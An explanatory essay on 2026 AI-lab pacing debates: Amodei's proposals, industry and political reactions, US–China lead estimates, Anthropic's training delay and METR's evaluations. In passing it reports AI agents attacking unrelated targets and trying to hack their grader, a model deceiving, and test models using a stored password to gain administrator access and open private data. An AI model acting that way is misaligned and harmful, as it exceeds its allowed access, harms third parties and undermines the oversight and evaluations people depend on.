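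Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In August OpenAI announced the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest planned run. Business Standard reported another reason for the slowdown besides the break-in: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level. The company said it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

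OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the dangers of the race. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause cost OpenAI money and time, but it was a repair before a launch, and the problem Pachocki described remained unsolved afterwards.

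Lawmakers were already pressing the companies to go further. In a statement on 4 September, those behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to immediately agree on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had joined the company earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks without government intervention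 or a coordinated slowdown. He said colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame".

Coxon wanted more than the petitioners. He wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. This admission from a current employee is more useful evidence than the resignation because it concerns what the company had prepared, not just what one researcher feared.

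Coxon's posts reached people who had never followed AI safety, including the singer Sheryl Crow, who shared them. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that public anger about data centres had merged with the safety researchers' fears about agents. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress were begging the speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI.

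### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

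He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Some reporters misunderstood it, perhaps because he referred to it only as "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an experiment, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described it as a joint project between the two companies, though one was the victim.

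Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders to confirm that companies do so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access close to that of an employee, a permanent place inside the company. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
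2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such a deal, so they would need the government's help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The third step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. For the levels in between, Amodei suggested testing powerful models before release and a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought a full pause was unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify.

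The evaluators come first because a company will not slow down because of a rival's promise if nobody can check it. Amodei said the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams.

### Why 2026 differs from 2023

Amodei explained that he had not supported the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong from current models, so an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

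He is right about the research, because OpenAI and Anthropic learned things from the July incidents that no experiment on GPT-4 could have taught them. But the institute had also wanted to use the pause to write shared safety rules and create auditors and regulators, which did not depend on capable models. The industry still lacked these in September 2026, when Amodei proposed common standards and outside assessors as new steps. His argument also means that a slowdown becomes worthwhile only when models are capable enough to be dangerous, which leaves little time to agree on one.

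### The replies

In the Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described that Saturday hour by hour. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX now owned xAI, posted "Dario is right", though he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown that summer. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

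These endorsements covered different things. Altman agreed with pacing and promised to give evaluators similar access, writing "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk committed to nothing specific. He later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

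Musk's version is nearly the reverse of Amodei's. Amodei wanted to slow the development of new abilities. If companies develop these abilities and only withhold them from the public, their researchers can still use the new models to build stronger ones, and dangerous agents can still escape during tests.

### Brakes, money and retreat

Berkowitz wrote that the day might "go down as the day AI changed", when the industry's leaders had promised to limit themselves. This presents the executives as the people who solve the problem. Yet no company had slowed any work that day, and only two of the four had promised a specific measure. Further down, Berkowitz was more careful. He doubted whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant, and he suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

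Nine days later, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), also in Axios, described the same executives as having little choice. Companies were set to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, according to the bank Goldman Sachs, and they would have to earn it back by outpacing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the companies should simply not use their vast computing power to improve models.

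The sums explain the pressure to hurry, but they do not show that slowing down is impossible. Altman had just announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was his real reason, he had given up an early chance to raise a great deal of money. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it.

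Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in its headline whether the proposed slowdown was "a Safety Pause or a Strategic Retreat". The article cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists did much to keep early research on recombinant DNA within safe limits, and the Boeing 737 Max, whose faults Boeing concealed under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It concluded that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. AI companies are both scientific and commercial rivals, so the employees' petition and the chief executives' essays can be sincere and still not change what the companies sell.

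### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. In October The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expanded on the charge, arguing that heavy rules would burden new companies more than rich established ones and that an agreement among the leaders to limit progress would protect their position. The magazine also pointed out that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei named, received some of its money from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

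In the two-company game, both companies earn more if both are careful, so they would profit from a binding agreement that also made them safer. Profiting from an agreement doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a good reason not to let the companies write the agreement alone. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Its connection to Anthropic is indirect, but an evaluator has to persuade people who distrust Anthropic.

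Sacks's dare was a fair test, but a refusal to slow down alone would fit both his account and Amodei's, because Amodei argues that a company cannot slow down much while its rivals do not. Coordination is harder to explain on Sacks's account, since companies that only wanted favourable rules would have little reason to let outsiders read their internal documents.

Karpf made a different objection that does not depend on Amodei's motives. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and added that Anthropic was currently winning it. Amodei partly accepts the point about penalties, since he wrote that regulation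 covering every American frontier company would be the most effective way to pace, but the step he could take at once carried no penalties.

### Trump and Beijing

Donald Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. This does not fit well with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies are unlikely to entrench them.

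Trump's slogan also shifts the danger from the technology, where Amodei's essay places it, to the prospect of China getting there first. Amodei's remedy is more time, but in Trump's version the United States has none to spare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Anyone who believes this will refuse almost any agreement, because even a small chance that the other side cheats outweighs the benefit.

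China also objected to the essay, calling it a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had given grounds for that reading. He wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, and a wider American lead over the next three to five years. He thought that lead would make it easier to negotiate limits later, so his plan would have China accept limits when the US was well ahead.

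### Would China catch up?

Amodei accepts part of the case against slowing down. He wrote that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Anthropic had warned earlier that Chinese labs were not far behind in model quality, despite having much less computing power. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, examined how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down.

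ChinaTalk starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, then considers how far behind they would be without American models to learn from. Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also benefit from stolen secrets, published research and training data that gets much cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

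The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. On past trends, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank IFP estimates that the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting computing power or automated research would considerably reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

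A rough calculation with the same figures shows why. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. If American labs gave up half of their computing power, they would lose one doubling. Their remaining lead would depend on whether Chinese labs could still gain 6.5 months by drafting, or would gain only half of the reduced American advantage.

| Computing power American labs keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if China still gains 6.5 months | Lead if China gains back half |
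|---|---|---|---|
| all | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 4.9 months |
| a quarter | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

The lead seems large enough to allow halving the computing power under either assumption. Cutting computing power to a quarter could use up all of the lead or only half, depending entirely on how drafting works.

ChinaTalk considers a second scenario, in which labs keep building but wait longer before releasing new models. It does not count this as pacing, because abilities would keep growing inside the labs. If drafting is worth about six months, and American companies delay releases by another six, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side might hardly change, and could even widen. This result is more relevant to release decisions than the first scenario,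 because it undercuts the claim that testing a model for longer gives China the lead.

Several assumptions deserve caution:

- IFP had little evidence on the value of distillation. It relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, which is a judgement and not a measurement.
- American labs have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says its early results show a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. If the defences hold, the American lead grows, but delaying releases then takes less away from Chinese labs. Nobody can count the same six months twice.
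- The average gap may hide the most important one. China appears to have drafted most, and come closest, in writing software, the skill behind both hacking and self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba had harvested 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.
- Estimates of the gap differ. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December. ChinaTalk argues that release dates understate the American lead, because American companies keep their best models private for months, and it adds about two months for this.

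Even on ChinaTalk's figures, the United States could slow down by only months without losing its lead, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Chinese labs that draft behind American ones would slow down too, which would close some of the difference but probably not all of it. The AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei's second essay, argues that the American lead is nowhere near long enough for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, try hard to negotiate a deal, and resume as slowly as the competition allows if the talks fail. If he is right about how hard alignment is, the size of the lead matters much less than whether China will agree to a deal.

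The New Indian Express doubted that the chip controls would help secure that agreement. It cited a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, and the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing data about incidents with Beijing might do more than export controls, yet Amodei gave the idea one sentence. The model is simplified, and a campaigner for a pause helped to write it, but the result fits common sense about why anyone would accept a limit.

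Verification is the harder obstacle. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they could not. Amodei modelled his speed limit on the Soviet-American missile agreements, but satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem inside a company, which is why Amodei put them first. China and the United States would both have to let comparable inspectors into their labs.

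### Conduct up to mid-November

OpenAI stopped work again eight days after the essay, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed without live internet access for frontier training, and with a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model tended to deceive. These expensive decisions suggest that the company took its incidents seriously. But both pauses responded to specific failures, and neither was a general slowdown of the kind Altman had endorsed.

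Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's evaluators appear to have broader access than OpenAI's.

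An early METR report shows that outsiders can reveal how fast a company is speeding up but have no power to slow it down. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which a company would not have chosen to publish about itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see.

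Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". On 9 November Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of projects to a professional standard in the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of paid freelance work. According to Anthropic's announcement, its earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

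These releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they look. Pretraining and further training take months, so companies had probably begun work on most of these models before the essay, and Amodei had asked for slower development, not a halt to releases. But the releases also show no slowdown that customers or rivals could see. A better sign of pacing would be a company starting a large training run later than it could have, without an incident forcing the delay. None of the four companies had announced such a delay by mid-November, and Anthropic became the first on 30 November.

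## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei disclosed in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic had already described the decision to investors in October, so its two accounts can be compared with each other and with the headlines.

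### What stopped and what carried on

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the whole passage on the discussion site LessWrong. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

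Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. These fractions assume that Anthropic makes up none of the lost time, but it could recover some if its researchers find a better way to train the model while they wait.

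The delay covers one stage of one model's training. Anthropic can still run smaller experiments and keep training and selling its existing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. It is holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", so "delay" is more accurate than the "paused" in StanislavKrym's title.

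Amodei announced a smaller restriction as an experiment. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei sees the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

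### Five proposals for a law

Amodei wanted Congress to require more than Anthropic was doing. He proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies assess the risks of their commercial models.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Every company covered by the law admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
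5. The government can block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth proposal would restrict companies far more than Anthropic's 14 days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every five or six weeks. If all three counted as advancing the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for a third to two fifths of the time, and researchers could use the previous model meanwhile. A 60-day wait is longer than the gap between models, so if the law covered every new model, the newest would always be off limits. Amodei, however, would apply the rule only to large jumps in ability.

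The fifth proposal contrasts with the draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional staff and that leaked in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, a federal judge would have to agree, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, treated the draft as a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants from Congress. That is reasonable, since companies negotiate over the text of bills. But Amodei has now publicly asked for stronger powers, which will make it awkward for Anthropic's lobbyists to argue for weaker ones.

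### "Over safety concerns"

Amodei denied that the delay was caused by a safety or security incident or by "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". The Associated Press headline nevertheless gave "safety concerns" as the cause. The story's second paragraph broadened his denial to "not due to a specific security incident or concern", so the headline and the text seem to contradict each other.

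Both can be defended, because "concern" has two meanings. Anthropic thought its safeguards were not good enough for the next model, which is a safety concern in the ordinary sense. Amodei ruled out only the suspicion that something had already gone wrong. Readers who saw only the headline could not tell which meaning was intended, and after a summer of break-ins they would probably have assumed that something had gone wrong.

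KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* made that guess easier. Its opening quoted Amodei on "a higher standard of safety" but left out the denial that came just before those words. The article then listed six incidents, from the attack on Hugging Face in July to an attempt to hack a Canadian government website in September. Only one involved Anthropic's own models. The article didn't say that the incidents had caused the delay, but the order of the story suggests it.

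In Axios, by contrast, Lotz wrote in her first sentence that Anthropic had "proactively delayed" pretraining. Her wording is closer to Amodei's than the Associated Press headline is, but "proactively" is his own description of his motive, which no reporter could check. In Entman's terms, the Associated Press headline gave a danger as the cause of the delay, while Axios gave the company's initiative.

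### What investors had read in October

On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The chapter on risks disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the model's weights and of its intellectual property. A Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, reported the delay five weeks before the essay.

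The October headlines were less accurate than the November ones. "Halts" suggests that Anthropic stopped a run already under way, and Reuters also wrote in its article that the company had "paused" training. If the filing and the essay concern the same model, as seems likely, pretraining was not due to begin until November, and Anthropic had only postponed the start.

The filing also gave details of four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Hindustan Times covered both the delay and the break-ins in one headline, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

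Anthropic responded to the break-ins separately, by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Better protection of the weights guards against theft, not against models getting out, as they had in the tests. The filing therefore supports Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay.

The filing supports Amodei's account of the motive less well. Reuters' report of it mentioned only theft, while Amodei also cited alignment. Model weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, and any company would want to guard them, so delaying to prevent theft was partly ordinary business prudence. The time spent on alignment is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up for safety, but the public learned of it only after the shares were on sale.

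Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model means lost sales. But Anthropic also warned that its business could suffer if AI advances beyond the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

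Neither warning should be given too much weight, because lawyers write risk chapters to cover every possibility, and Anthropic's ran to 93 of 335 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought Anthropic's case was different because the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that AI's abilities could outpace its safety.

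In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic told investors pacing was something for the whole industry to do. The company would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but not the other measures. He thought it was playing down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic had described the same fact to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as "safety leadership." The complaint is accurate, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a delay that cost nothing would be neither a risk nor a sacrifice.

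### The share price

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest share offering on record, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The shares then swung widely:

| Date | Price | |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $111.50 | first trade |
| 19 November | $97.17 | close |
| 25 November | $73.85 | low of the day |
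| 27 November | $91.88 | close, calculated from the next day's rise |
| 30 November | $106.45 | close, up 15.9% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | close, up 8.3% |

The fifth row does not show that investors reward caution. The S-1 had already disclosed the delay, so the shares had never traded without that information in public. Even if investors reacted to the essay, they were reacting as much to Amodei's plans for legislation or the attention he attracted as to the six-week delay.

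Index buying was a rival explanation for the rise in Anthropic's shares. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and funds that copy an index have to buy its members. Tech Trenches put the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's gain came later, when investors had already had hours to read the essay and the time for index buying was approaching. The shares jumped again on 3 December, without a new essay, when Nasdaq said that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German article for investors, said that this jump probably already included part of the index effect.

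Index buying does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). MSCI had announced its decision well before the 30th, and some traders probably bought early, since the shares had already gained 24% from their low by the previous Friday. No one can say how much each cause contributed to the 15.9% rise, so the safest reading is that the essay did not scare investors away.

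### Whether anybody can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Tech Trenches mainly objected that the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Even so, the blog accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

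A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining several models and would have spent the next weeks on further training anyway. This is plausible, since the three models completed between July and October gave the company plenty to work on. In that case the gap would still be real, but it would have set the company back by much less than six weeks.

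Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replied that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety. The transfers are a better answer than the delay, because employees notice when their colleagues change jobs. Jacob Young, also commenting, expected someone to blow the whistle if the company was using the announcement as cover. Neither argument shows how the company used the computing power it had reserved for the run. Knowing that would settle most of Archimedes' doubt, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators are well placed to ask.

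The 14-day rule is harder to verify. Anthropic requires capability research to wait but not safety research, and much work serves both. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches noted that he did not commit Anthropic to having anyone check the 14 days or publish a log of which projects used the new model. By the reasoning of *Decoding Intentions*, a restriction is a weak signal if outsiders cannot see when it is broken, even if the company sincerely keeps it.

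### Twice as fast

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 gives a sense of the delay's scale. METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One input was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

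METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though it was very unsure of that number. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them casually in Slack polls and because one person's speed does not translate into the company's.

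The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Further automation could push the pace higher. Including unreleased models also affects the result. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

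The six-week delay looks small beside this speedup. Even if it stopped all of Anthropic's progress, which it does not, the company would still make 46 weeks of progress that year at 1.9 times the old rate, or about 1.7 years' worth at the old speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

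Several headlines used the estimate to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* contrasted the acceleration with Amodei's September appeal, and Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI. But METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period before it, and about eleven months of that year had passed when Amodei made his appeal. The estimate therefore shows how fast the company was moving when he asked everyone to slow down, but not whether Anthropic slowed afterwards.

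Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he said in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details could speed up other developers and were also commercially sensitive. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact the same pages, so the redactions alone are not evidence of caution.

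### OpenAI's measure of progress

OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first should be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that they could not know whether other labs kept to comparable standards.

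OpenAI suggested setting thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half at one point and one eighth at the next, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI also promised to publish its own figures, although competitors could learn from them.

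Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, but the two companies disagree about who should enforce a limit. Amodei wants a law enforced by public agencies. OpenAI proposed shared standards for the labs, but did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot verify figures that come from OpenAI's internal code.

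A more basic objection is that companies can improve a model without lowering its perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses, the logarithm of perplexity, were about the same, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished them. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

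Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to spend the time finding better training methods. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was one such alignment problem. Lorica would therefore also track how much AI contributes to building new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. The warning also applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, because the company postponed pretraining but could still improve the models it had already pretrained.

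## What press coverage emphasised and how it affects readers

The Associated Press and Axios described Anthropic's delay differently, but their accounts do not show what the press usually emphasises. To find out, communication scholars use content analysis, sorting hundreds or thousands of articles into categories and counting them. To learn how coverage affects readers, they run experiments in which different people read different versions of the news.

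### How researchers count frames

The results of a content analysis depend on the outlets, dates and search words chosen. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched eight newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" because a search for "AI" also caught things like authors' initials. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, chose 18 popular free websites to capture the news that most people see, and left out the paywalled New York Times and Washington Post.

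Next, the researchers write a codebook, which lists and defines the categories, and several coders apply it separately to the same articles. If the coders often disagree, the researchers clarify the definitions or retrain the coders. Some agreement is luck, since two people who sort sentences at random into three categories will agree a third of the time. One common correction subtracts that third and rescales the rest, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In Ryazanov and colleagues' study, two coders sorted sentences into three categories and agreed more than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the corrected figure is (0.75 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.63. Zai and colleagues' eleven coders reached 0.70 on frames after a similar correction.

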